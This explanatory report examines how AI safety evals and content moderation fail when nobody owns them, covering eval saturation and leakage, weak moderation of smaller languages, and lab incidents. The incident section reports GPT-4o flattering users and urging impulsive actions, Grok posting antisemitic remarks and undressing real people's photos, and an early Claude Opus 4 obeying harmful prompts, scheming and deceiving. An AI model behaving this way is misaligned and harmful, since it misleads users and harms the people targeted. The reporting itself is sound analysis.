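Age could also explain why tests whose authors have left find few bugs. Such a test is likely to be old and may cover old code that rarely breaks, so it would find few bugs even if somebody maintained it perfectly. Herzig and Nagappan add that it can preserve knowledge that nobody on the current team has, which is a good reason not to delete it just because its owner is gone.

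The results for mailing lists are also mixed. Suites that named more mailing lists as owners found fewer bugs per run, perhaps because responsibility was unclear or because groups tend to own general steps such as setting up the test machine. Suites owned by larger mailing lists found more bugs per run, the opposite of what diffusion of responsibility would produce.

The researchers also reported that facts about a suite's owners predicted very well whether it raised more false alarms than the median. The number of owners alone separated the two halves with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This is hard to reconcile with their own table, which gives a rank correlation of only 0.09 between the number of owners and false alarms. A measure that separates the halves that well should have a correlation of roughly 0.4 or more. The safest reading is that tests do somewhat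 worse when their owners have left or are scattered across the company, but there is no proof that the owners are the reason.

### How an eval wears out

Eval suites for AI models have the same problems, and some of their own because the models change so quickly. A suite that nobody edits can become useless in three ways.

A test suite that nobody maintains can become too easy for newer models. Suppose a suite has 500 harmful requests. One model answers 20% of them and its successor answers 10%, so the number of failures falls from about 100 to about 50. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, since the standard error of the difference is about 11. If two later models answer 1% and 0.5%, the failure rate has halved again, but the expected number of failures falls only from 5 to 2.5. That difference is smaller than its standard error of 2.7, so the results no longer show which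 model is safer.

A larger suite would help, but the company would need about 2,400 requests per suite to make the second gap twice its standard error. For the 200 suites in the earlier example, somebody would have to write or check 480,000 requests in 20 languages. Using harder requests is usually better, although writing them also takes expert time. Suites age this way even when they have an attentive owner, and the main obstacle to fixing the problem is money.

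Answers can also leak into the training data. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact copies of questions and answers from well-known language tests. Depending on the test, C4 contained 2% to 25% of the answers to tests that required models to write text, such as summaries, and from under 2% to over 50% of the questions in tests of language understanding. Some of the material was on the web before researchers turned it into a test, and people can upload a test afterwards. The search ignored capital letters and punctuation but would have missed any rewording, so the true overlap was probably larger.

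A safety test that leaks into a model's training data makes the model look safer than it is. If a model refuses 80% of harmful requests in general, but has learned from the leaked material to refuse a specific quarter of the test's requests, it will score 85% (0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 80%). A leak may be found only after training. Dodge and colleagues recount that OpenAI discovered after training GPT-3 that a bug had left some test material in the data. Retraining would have cost too much, so OpenAI estimated the effect on the scores instead.

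Keeping a suite private reduces this risk but prevents outsiders from checking its quality. Dodge and colleagues favour having people write new questions continually, as Dynabench does. This work is permanent, so it needs somebody to fund the writers and somebody to manage them.

Third, the grader can change. Many suites are too large for people to mark, so a classifier or another language model marks each response as acceptable or not. If the grader changes, the scores change even if the model and the questions stay the same.

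Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Pozzobon and others used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a model will continue them with toxic text. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks.

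Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, since slurs and coded language keep changing. But it did not let users stay on an old version, and it announced only some updates, and only in an online group. Someone comparing a new model's score with an older published one could have mistaken the change in Perspective for an improvement in safety. The upkeep itself caused this problem because the people maintaining the grader were not in touch with the people relying on it.

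EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives every test in its evaluation software a version number. Anyone who changes a test in a way that affects its scores has to raise the number and record the date and the reason. MLCommons also publishes numbered versions of its safety benchmark, AILuminate, and a working group from companies, universities and civil society maintains it. Because several organisations are involved, the benchmark is more likely to survive if one of them leaves.

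Version numbers record only the changes people make, so a test keeps the same number when models reach its maximum score or its answers leak. Records also don't show which tests nobody thought to write. For instance, OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) when it released an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

An owner could watch for these problems by deciding in advance when to replace a suite. It might be due for replacement once two models in a row fail fewer than ten of its requests, or once a search finds more than 5% of the requests in the training data. To check the grader, the owner could keep 200 responses that people have marked and have the grader mark them again before each release. If its marks had shifted, the team would need to grade the previous model again before comparing it with the new one.

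## Why do smaller languages get weaker protection?

Social media companies had to moderate posts in many languages years before chatbots became popular, and journalists and human rights groups have documented the failures. The companies usually built filters and hired reviewers for English first, and often left other languages until a crisis. These languages are "smaller" mainly because developers have less labelled text for training software. Maghrebi Arabic, for example, a group of North African dialects that researchers class as low-resource, has about 100 million speakers, according to the Internet Society Foundation's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025).

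A smaller language may get weaker protection because nobody at the company was responsible for it, because the person responsible had too few staff or too little data, or because managers knew about the gap and chose to spend the money elsewhere. Naming an owner solves only the first problem. The explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, because an owner who lacks staff usually has a manager who declined to pay for them.

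### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2012, about 1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. The government then opened the phone market to competition, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and phone companies let customers use Facebook without paying for data. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) reports that Facebook had 7.3 million active users there in 2015 and 18 million in 2018. Some users posted calls to kill the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. By April 2018, about 700,000 Rohingya had fled a military crackdown.

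In 2014 Facebook had one reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. The form for reporting a post was in English, which most people in Myanmar do not speak. Many reports went to English-reading reviewers on an outsourced team in Manila run by the consulting firm Accenture. One of them told Reuters that when they could not read a possible case of hate speech, they said so, and "the client had to solve that." But Facebook, the client, had almost no one who could read Burmese.

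Outsiders repeatedly tried to find someone at Facebook who would deal with the problem. Aela Callan, a filmmaker, met one of its vice presidents in November 2013. He referred her to a project for bringing the internet to developing countries and to two officials, one of whom worked with civil society groups. She said none of them could deal with the actual problem. In another case, activists complained for six weeks about a post that called an aid worker a traitor. An employee finally explained that Facebook had rejected the report because the user had reported the photograph instead of the comment above it.

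Automated tools did not make up for the shortage of people. Facebook's translation feature translated a call to kill every "kalar" in Myanmar as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The company said it used a different system to detect hate speech, but an official admitted that this system also struggled with Burmese because of how computers display its fonts.

In 2017 Facebook began removing posts that contained "kalar", a Burmese word often used as an insult for Muslims and people of South Asian origin. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word 'Kalar' in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) explains that the same characters appear in the Burmese words for chair, split pea, camel and curtain. Burmese writers do not normally put spaces between words, so a filter cannot simply look for the slur as a separate word. Facebook also removed posts in which people discussed the slur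 or objected to it. Dozens of users reported temporary bans, according to AFP's *Facebook 'ban' of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*.

A Burmese speaker with a dictionary could have found most of these problems before launch. Facebook had removed posts about chairs, but posts from 2013 and September 2017 that used the word in calls for violence, including the destruction of an ethnic group, were still visible in August 2018. Facebook may have relaxed the filter by then, or the filter may have missed them.

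### What a count of moderators leaves out

By June 2018 Accenture had moved the work to Kuala Lumpur, where Burmese speakers were easier to recruit, and about 60 people there reviewed posts from Myanmar. *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the sustainable business consultancy BSR, reports a plan to have 100 staff working on Myanmar by the end of the year.

| | Reviewers | Users | Reviewers per million users |
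|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 4 | 7.3 million | 0.5 |
| June 2018 | about 60 | 18 million | 3.3 |
| End of 2018 (planned) | 100 | about 20 million | 5 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The first two rows count outside contractors, and the 2015 row also counts the reviewers in Dublin. The figure of 100 may include staff who did not review posts. BSR also used a higher estimate of user numbers. When Reuters asked how many Burmese speakers Facebook had worldwide, an official said it was "impossible to know", which suggests nobody was keeping track.

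Even an exact count of reviewers would overstate the protection. Four reviewers who each work 40 hours a week cover 160 of the week's 168 hours, so in 2015 there was on average less than one reviewer on duty for 7.3 million users. Sixty reviewers provide about 14 at a time. If some of them also review posts in other languages, fewer are available for Burmese, although each language's total may count them in full.

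The count also leaves out what reviewers do. Former reviewers told Reuters that they only worked through a queue, made up mostly of posts that users had reported, and did not search for hate speech. Nobody had the job of looking for unreported posts, which helps explain why Reuters could find more than 1,000 abusive posts, comments and images in August 2018, some of them six years old, after the number of reviewers had grown about fifteenfold.

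The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. This makes it easier to see when a platform neglects a language such as Latvian, but the requirement does not cover Burmese, Amharic or Arabic.

The evidence on Myanmar mainly supports the view that Facebook chose not to invest. More than a dozen employees attended a talk about anti-Muslim violence at its headquarters in March 2015, and about a dozen attended another two months later, so Facebook did not lack information. It could also have afforded more reviewers. Reviewers in Kuala Lumpur earned up to about $1,000 a month, so wages for 60 of them would be at most about $720,000 a year, less than 0.005% of Facebook's 2017 net income of $15.9 billion, though Accenture's fees would add to the cost. Problems with Burmese fonts could explain a poor classifier, but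 not why there were only four reviewers.

The lack of an owner probably made it easier not to invest in protecting smaller languages. If nobody is responsible for Burmese, for example, nobody has to request a budget for it, so no manager has to refuse one.

### Ethiopia had reviewers but poor detection

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, could not say that it had overlooked Ethiopia. Ndegwa and Smith (2021), in *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia*, wrote as Meta's director of public policy for East Africa and its director of global content management. They said that Meta had placed Ethiopia in its highest risk category two years earlier. By November 2021, a year into the war in the Tigray region, its protection differed by language:

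| Language | Human review | Automatic detection of hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Yes | Yes |
| Oromo | Yes | Yes |
| Somali | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Tigrinya | Yes | Not mentioned |

Whether a tool protects someone depends on the language their attacker writes in, so the lack of one for Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, does not mean that only Tigrayans lacked protection. Much of the abuse that Amnesty International (2023) describes came from government supporters, who probably wrote mostly in Amharic.

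Other accounts cast doubt on the detection tools. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says that Facebook still had no classifiers for hate speech or misinformation in Ethiopia in late 2021. According to the International Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, internal documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen showed that the hate speech algorithm could not adequately detect harmful posts in Amharic or Oromo. The simplest explanation that fits these accounts is that Meta's classifiers worked badly or had been introduced only recently.

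Ndegwa and Smith reported that Meta had acted on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia between May and October 2021, and had detected about 98% of them before any user reported them. That percentage covers only the posts Meta acted on, not all the hate speech people posted. Suppose people publish 100,000 hateful posts, a classifier finds 9,800 of them, and reviewers remove another 200 after users report them. The company has detected 98% of what it removed before any user reported it, but 90% of the hateful posts stay up. If the company ignored users' reports, its detection figure would be higher.

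Some users did feel ignored. Several sides targeted Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty researcher, for his work. He said that when he reported posts about himself, he got either no reply or a late one saying the posts broke no rules. In December 2020, Facebook pages accused Itsay Assefa, a Tigrayan man, of supporting an armed group. Militia members killed him about two years later. According to his daughter, his killers repeated the accusations, and some of the posts were still up in May 2023.

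Language also changed during the war. A former Facebook moderator told Amnesty that after the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, used the phrase "daytime hyenas", other Ethiopians began using it for Tigrayans. "Junta" became another code word for them. Someone who follows Ethiopian politics could add such terms to a filter within a day, and Meta did expand its list of slurs in all four languages.

An outside test suggests that detection was still poor in 2022. Global Witness, a campaign group, and the legal non-profit Foxglove wrote twelve adverts calling for the murder of people from Ethiopia's three main ethnic groups. PBS's *Facebook's system approved dehumanizing hate speech* reports that Facebook's systems approved them all. If the systems caught a quarter of such adverts, all twelve would get through only about 3% of the time (0.75¹²). That figure assumes the results were independent, but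 the adverts may have resembled one another. Facebook may also check adverts differently from posts. Three months earlier, Facebook had failed a similar Global Witness test with hate speech in Myanmar. That was almost four years after Mark Zuckerberg told American senators that the company was hiring dozens more Burmese speakers.

Meta clearly had people responsible for protection in Ethiopia, as well as reviewers in four languages. The evidence therefore suggests that these owners lacked adequate tools and that Meta invested late. It first translated its rules into Amharic and Oromo after violence in June 2020 killed at least 177 people. According to Haugen, the company usually added languages "under crisis conditions", and even a minimal system could take a year to build. Languages added this way would have little protection during the crisis itself.

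### Two languages, two kinds of error

During fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Meta wrongly removed more content in Arabic than in Hebrew, in proportion to the number of speakers, and was more likely to miss violations in Hebrew, according to an investigation by BSR. Meta had asked for the investigation on the recommendation of the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions. BSR found that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and outsourced moderators in the weeks before the fighting. On peak days cases rose as much as tenfold, and there were too few reviewers in both languages.

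Meta therefore missed more abuse in Hebrew, where it had no classifier, and restricted more harmless speech in Arabic, where its classifier was inaccurate. BSR found no evidence of intentional bias. It could not fully compare the two languages because nobody knew how much violating content each contained, and Meta had no specific measure of the violations it missed.

An employee of an outsourcing company caused one of the errors while using a US Treasury list to update a list of blocked hashtags. The Treasury list included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. The employee added #AlAqsa, which people were using to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam, and Facebook then hid the hashtag from search results. BSR attributed errors like this to "a lack of oversight". An outsourced worker could change the list of blocked hashtags without approval from anyone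 at Meta who understood the term.

This is the clearest case of a missing owner, and Meta responded by assigning one. Meta (2022) said that its own experts now had to approve keywords that outsourced staff proposed, and that internal teams were responsible for maintaining the lists. A year later, Meta (2023) reported that it knew of no comparable errors since the change. That is some evidence that the new procedure worked, because users quickly notice when a popular hashtag disappears. It is weaker evidence that the lists include all the terms they should.

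The Hebrew classifier was harder to maintain than to launch. Meta had introduced the classifier by September 2022 and marked BSR's recommendation as complete a year later. But 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights organisation, says that Meta acknowledged weaknesses in the classifier in internal documents from October 2023. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) reports that Meta had experts grade moderation decisions in languages including English, Arabic and Thai, but that internal documents described such grading as "unfeasible" for some decisions in Hebrew. A former employee blamed a shortage of reviewers who knew Hebrew. Meta replied that it had several ways of measuring accuracy in Hebrew, including checks by Hebrew speakers.

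If the former employee is right, Meta had enough people to build the classifier but too few to tell whether it was working. A classifier needs upkeep after the project to build it ends, so "complete" is a poor label for it. *Israel and Palestine*, by the free-expression campaign group ARTICLE 19, later criticised Meta for continuing to allow inflammatory speech in Hebrew.

In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. It said it had already been doing four of these before BSR's review, and its definition of "complete" included partial implementation. Meta dropped a plan to track hate speech separately for each group under attack, which would have shown, for example, whether antisemitic posts were increasing. It said it lacked the resources and capacity and had other priorities.

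### Who reviews which dialect?

A company has to decide what counts as one language before it can assign it an owner. Moderation software typically identifies a post's language and then puts the post in a queue for reviewers who read that language. If the software labels every Arabic dialect "Arabic", a post from Gaza may go to a reviewer from Morocco, who may misunderstand expressions used in Gaza.

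BSR thought this might explain some of the wrongful removals in 2021. It also warned that if reviewers often misread Palestinian Arabic, Meta's Arabic classifiers could learn the same mistakes, because Meta trained them on reviewers' decisions. Testing the classifiers against those decisions wouldn't reveal the mistakes, so Meta would need someone who knows the dialect to label a new sample.

In November 2024, just over two years after BSR published its recommendations, Meta introduced software that identifies Arabic dialects and sends posts to the moderators most likely to understand them. Meta expects this to reduce mistakes but has published no before-and-after figures.

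The same difficulty arises when a language is spoken in several countries. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an American non-profit organisation, spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil and Quechua. It discusses a "one language, multi-country" approach, which pools reviewers across countries and makes it easier to cover nights and surges. But a Kenyan reviewer may read Kiswahili perfectly and still miss an insult that depends on Tanzanian politics, and someone in Chennai may not recognise a Tamil expression from Sri Lanka.

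Dividing a language more finely creates more work. In the earlier example of 400 slices, each extra language added 20, so splitting Arabic into five dialects would add 80, since Arabic already counts as one language. A classifier and its tests also cost about the same however many people use them. If supporting one dialect costs a hypothetical $400,000 a year, that is less than half a cent per user for 100 million users but 20 cents per user for 2 million. Managers who compare costs with revenue will tend to leave the smallest languages until last, even if the risk to each user is greater.

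Companies often attribute weak tools to a lack of training data. Meta said this about Hebrew, arguing that accurate classifiers are harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages. For *Think Outside the Data* (2025), Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 AI experts working on harmful content in the four languages that the Center for Democracy & Technology studied. They found causes beyond scarce data, including the conduct of technology companies. The two studies are not fully independent, because Elswah worked on both.

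Labelled data can be scarce because nobody has paid people to label it. A platform with millions of users in a language already has their posts and its reviewers' past decisions. Outside researchers usually have much less, yet academics have published labelled hate speech datasets in 15 African languages, including Amharic and Oromo. A lack of data is a better excuse for a small AI company entering a new market than for a platform that has operated there for ten years.

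### Can a guardrail borrow its English?

An AI company might translate messages into English and use an English classifier instead of building one for each language. *From Detection to Counterspeech* (Chala, 2026) tested this approach and two classifiers built for African languages on Ethiopian social media posts. The classifiers detect hate speech on social media, but guardrails for language models often rely on similar software.

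Two people labelled 838 posts from Facebook, X and TikTok, of which 470 were in Amharic and 368 in Oromo. They judged 597 to be hateful. Chala compared their labels with the results of three classifiers:

- Perspective, the toxicity service that Google is closing, supports neither language. Given human translations into English, it found only about a tenth of the hateful posts.
- A model trained on hate speech in African languages did far better on Amharic but very badly on Oromo.
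- A model built only for Amharic also did far better than Perspective. Chala did not test it on Oromo.

People did the translations, so machine translation errors like Facebook's "rainbow" cannot explain the poor result. A classifier trained to detect abuse in English comments may not recognize "daytime hyena" as an insult. Oromo did worst even though it has more first-language speakers in Ethiopia than Amharic, another sign that the number of speakers does not determine how well a language is protected.

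All the classifiers missed hateful posts more often than they flagged harmless ones. Chala points out that a tool that cannot read a language produces no flags. This is the silent failure described earlier, except that the filter never worked. Evals can fail the same way. If the software that grades a model's answers cannot read Oromo, it may mark every dangerous answer in Oromo as safe.

The results do not apply directly to the newest guardrails, because Perspective is an old tool and current language models can read many more languages. Chala also selected posts from political pages and major crises, which probably contain more coded abuse than ordinary conversation. But a company cannot assume that a model that reads Oromo also recognises a threat written in it. The safety tests for Southeast Asian languages described earlier exist for this reason, and each new language needs similar tests.

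An average across languages can hide the gap. Suppose 95% of harmful messages are in English and a guardrail catches 90% of them, while 5% are in Oromo and it catches 10% of those. It catches 86% overall, even though Oromo speakers have almost no protection. A company therefore has to report the catch rate for each language separately and test enough messages to measure it reliably. Measuring a catch rate to within five percentage points takes about 385 harmful messages, and an owner who can't afford them cannot know whether the guardrail works.

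### When local groups do the work

In Myanmar and Ethiopia, local organisations and volunteers did much of the work that Facebook's systems failed to do. Activists in Myanmar found dangerous posts and sent them to Facebook through a private group. In 2018 Zuckerberg said in an interview that Facebook's systems had detected and removed inflammatory messages the previous September. Six local organisations replied, "We believe your system, in this case, was us", and he apologised.

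These groups knew the language and had a strong reason to act, so in some ways they were better placed than anyone at Facebook. But they could not remove a post, adjust a filter or see what happened to most of their reports. One group told BSR that it felt as if Facebook had "outsourced the job to us", and that the group lacked the resources to do it. WIRED's *How Facebook's Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* reports that after Facebook introduced the "kalar" filter, angry users blamed the local volunteers who helped to flag dangerous posts. The volunteers had not made the decision to introduce the filter, and Facebook appears to have consulted few local people about it.

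Ethiopian volunteers do similar work without pay. Chala interviewed 20 volunteers who check facts, report posts or publicly answer hate speech, and found that they face political risks and the strain of reading abuse every day. The platforms benefit from their reports without crediting them.

Meta has a more formal arrangement called Trusted Partners, in which selected organisations can report posts through a special channel. After reviewing the programme at the end of 2023, it clarified what the channel was for and gave partners better tools. Meta says this has made its responses faster but gives no response times. Its own staffing still limits how much partners can achieve. In 2023 it said it could add new partners only if it had enough staff to handle their reports.

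A local group would need money and some authority to own part of a safety system. An AI company could pay an organisation to maintain the Swahili test messages and add new expressions as they appear. It could also let the organisation delay a release if the guardrail failed too many of the tests. A named employee at the company would have to answer the organisation's reports by a fixed deadline. BSR recommended that Facebook fund local organisations that supported its moderation, and that Facebook lead the work with its own team of people who understood Myanmar.

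Working inside the country can be dangerous. Some of the people BSR interviewed feared that local Facebook staff would give Myanmar's government someone to threaten, and partner organisations could face the same pressure. Groups may also have political aims. Chala describes rival Ethiopian groups organising mass reports of both real abuse and content they merely opposed. If a company let one group decide which words to block, that group could use the filter against its opponents. The company would need partners from several communities, and an employee who knew enough about the country to settle their disagreements.

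## What do the labs' own incident reports show?

AI companies sometimes publish an account of a serious failure. These accounts seldom say who was responsible for the part that failed, so readers often can't tell whether it had an owner. The same questions are still worth asking about each incident: which part failed, whether it had an owner with enough information and authority to act, who noticed the failure, how long it lasted, and what the company changed.

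Published incidents are a biased sample. Anthropic has published the most about its own mistakes, so it appears here more often than its rivals. The evidence on xAI comes mainly from short company statements and journalists' interviews with staff, many of whom were anonymous.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, over April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and some relied on it for deeply personal advice.

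The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to a response because it agrees with them. This kind of training scores responses with a weighted mix of signals, so adding a signal reduces the influence of the others. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A separate owner for each change could easily have missed this, because the problem came from the combination.

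OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's written rules for its models discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small group of users, but this could not make up for the missing test, because people who enjoy flattery tend to rate it highly.

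Suitable tests already existed. Anthropic describes one in its system card for Claude Opus 4, published the following month. An automated tester gives the model a controversial opinion and asks for its view, then rewinds the conversation and presents the opposite opinion to see whether the model agrees with both. Anthropic also used a method that researchers published in 2023, which measures how much warmer a model's feedback becomes when users say they wrote the work.

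Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the new GPT-4o was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than sycophancy, which they did not explicitly flag. OpenAI released it anyway because the test results were good and the trial users liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call". Someone responsible for sycophancy might have followed up on the testers' unease by measuring it before the release decision. Management could have overruled that person too, because problems with a model's personality were not yet formal grounds for stopping a release.

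By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in use for four or five days.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality problems, deception and invented facts as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small changes. It did not name anyone responsible for these commitments. Outsiders can check whether a system card includes sycophancy results, but they would find it much harder to learn whether testers' doubts can now stop a launch.

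### Three changes to Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which replies publicly to users of his social network X. In February 2025, an xAI employee added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The employee thought the change would help and asked nobody to confirm it, according to the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, whom Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes. Users could read the prompt, so they found the line, and xAI removed it.

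Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He also said the system was working as it should. Publishing the prompt helped outsiders find the fault, but one employee had been able to change the instructions for every user without a colleague's approval.

On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said its review process for such changes "was circumvented". According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved.

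xAI promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also said it would publish its prompts and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock, SpaceDaily reports. An owner's approval means little if colleagues can publish a change without it. The software therefore has to reject any change that an authorised second person has not approved.

The next failure came less than eight weeks later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code that the Grok account depended on, which restored old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. Grok then made antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.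 American lawmakers asked xAI which of the checks promised in May it had put in place (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

The old code may not be the whole explanation. Czopek (2025) notes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. If the old code was to blame, an owner of the prompt could have prevented the incident by deleting instructions that were no longer in use. But if the published change contributed, an owner would have had to persuade xAI not to use wording it had chosen.

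### Warnings about Grok's images

In December 2025, xAI added Grok's image editing tools to X, so anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph. Late that month, large numbers of users began asking it to undress real people. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report these estimates in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, along with accounts from more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI.

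X's existing filters were poorly suited to the new feature because they normally found child abuse images by comparing them with a database of known illegal ones, and a newly edited picture would not automatically match anything in it. Suitable guardrails were available. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that a company can scan an image for children and make the model more cautious if it finds one. Gold explains in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* that this slows responses, uses more computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests.

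Staff had known of the danger for months. X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. In June, a post on X about Grok altering pictures of real women had more than 27 million views. One person who worked on the image generator said requests to undress people had been common since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them.

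Ownership was also unclear. Members of X's safety teams struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact, although the two companies had merged in March 2025. According to Gold's sources, the safety team at X had little or no oversight of what Grok posted. xAI's AI safety team, whose job was to prevent major harms such as the use of Grok to build cyberweapons, had two or three people for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens.

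A clear contact might have made little difference, though. One of Gold's sources said that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and had complained to staff about restrictions on the image generator at a meeting shortly before the scandal. Former employees also told Siddiqui and colleagues that management ignored internal warnings while trying to make Grok more popular.

xAI was slow to respond once the images spread. An "apology" from Grok for one such image was text that the chatbot had generated at a user's request, and by January 2 the company itself had been silent for days, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology* (2026). X then said it would suspend users who made illegal images, but announced no fix to Grok.

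xAI first limited image generation to paying users, then said on January 14 that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing (Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026)). Siddiqui and colleagues found that American users could still make such images in the separate Grok app. Musk said he was not aware of Grok generating any naked images of minors, and that it would refuse to produce anything illegal. Authorities in California, Britain and the EU opened investigations, and xAI advertised new safety jobs.

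### Who left xAI?

Several people with safety responsibilities left around this time.

| Date | Person | Role |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Devin Kim | Engineer who says he raised safety concerns |
| Early December 2025 | Vincent Stark | Head of product safety |
| Early December 2025 | Norman Mu | Led the post-training and reasoning safety team |
| Early December 2025 | Alex Chen | Led work on personality and model behaviour |
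| February 10, 2026 | Jimmy Ba | Co-founder who led research and safety |

The December dates are when the three announced they were leaving. Their departures cannot explain why Grok was already undressing people in the spring, though they may have slowed xAI's response in January. All three were still in their jobs when X's safety teams gave their warnings, so having people in charge of safety did not prevent the scandal.

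*X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) describes Ba's departure as part of a wider exodus that included half of xAI's 12 founders. Musk said that xAI had parted with some people in a reorganisation to work faster. Former employees gave The Verge a different account, and one said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" (The Decoder, *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*). xAI did not answer detailed questions from the *Washington Post*, and CNN received only an automated email saying "Legacy Media Lies".

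The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, paraphrases Musk as also saying that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. If xAI works this way, it creates the conditions for the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané described. Someone at X with an urgent warning about Grok would still need to know whom to call.

In June 2026, Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court. He says he repeatedly warned his supervisors and that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders on safety (Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). His concerns included discrimination and information about weapons, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026).

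Barrientos reports in *AI Safety Engineer Claims xAI Fired Him for Raising Grok Concerns* that the suit also accuses Ba of ignoring safety directives. These are one side's allegations. If they are true, the senior person in charge of safety at xAI did not act on it, and an employee who tried to lost his job.

### The dataset missing from Claude's training

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its testers found that early versions would obey almost any system prompt. When prompted to act as a dark web shopping assistant, the model tried to buy fentanyl and stolen identities in a simulated environment and searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Outside testers advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic thought the model's obedience to system prompts explained most of the outside testers' findings.

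While investigating, Anthropic found that it had "mistakenly omitted" the only set of training examples that contained harmful system prompts. Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote at the time that a colleague who worked on that stage of training had pointed out the omission on Slack. He blamed it at least partly on a typo in a configuration file. Anthropic does not think the missing data was the only cause, and it needed several changes to training before the model mostly refused such instructions.

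Someone had prepared the examples, so the dataset may well have had an owner, but there seems to have been no check that the examples had reached the model. A script could compare the datasets planned for a training run with those the run loaded, and alert the owner to any difference. Instead, Anthropic relied on tests to reveal the symptom and on a colleague to recognise the cause. The tests worked, and the company found the fault before release.

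Anthropic also found that about 150,000 transcripts from an earlier experiment had ended up in the training data for Claude Opus 4. For that experiment, Anthropic's researchers had invented a story in which the company trained Claude to dismiss concerns about animal welfare, and they had published the resulting conversations. The transcripts in the training data lacked the prompts that explained the fiction, and an early version of the model sometimes treated details of the story as real. Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment for this model.

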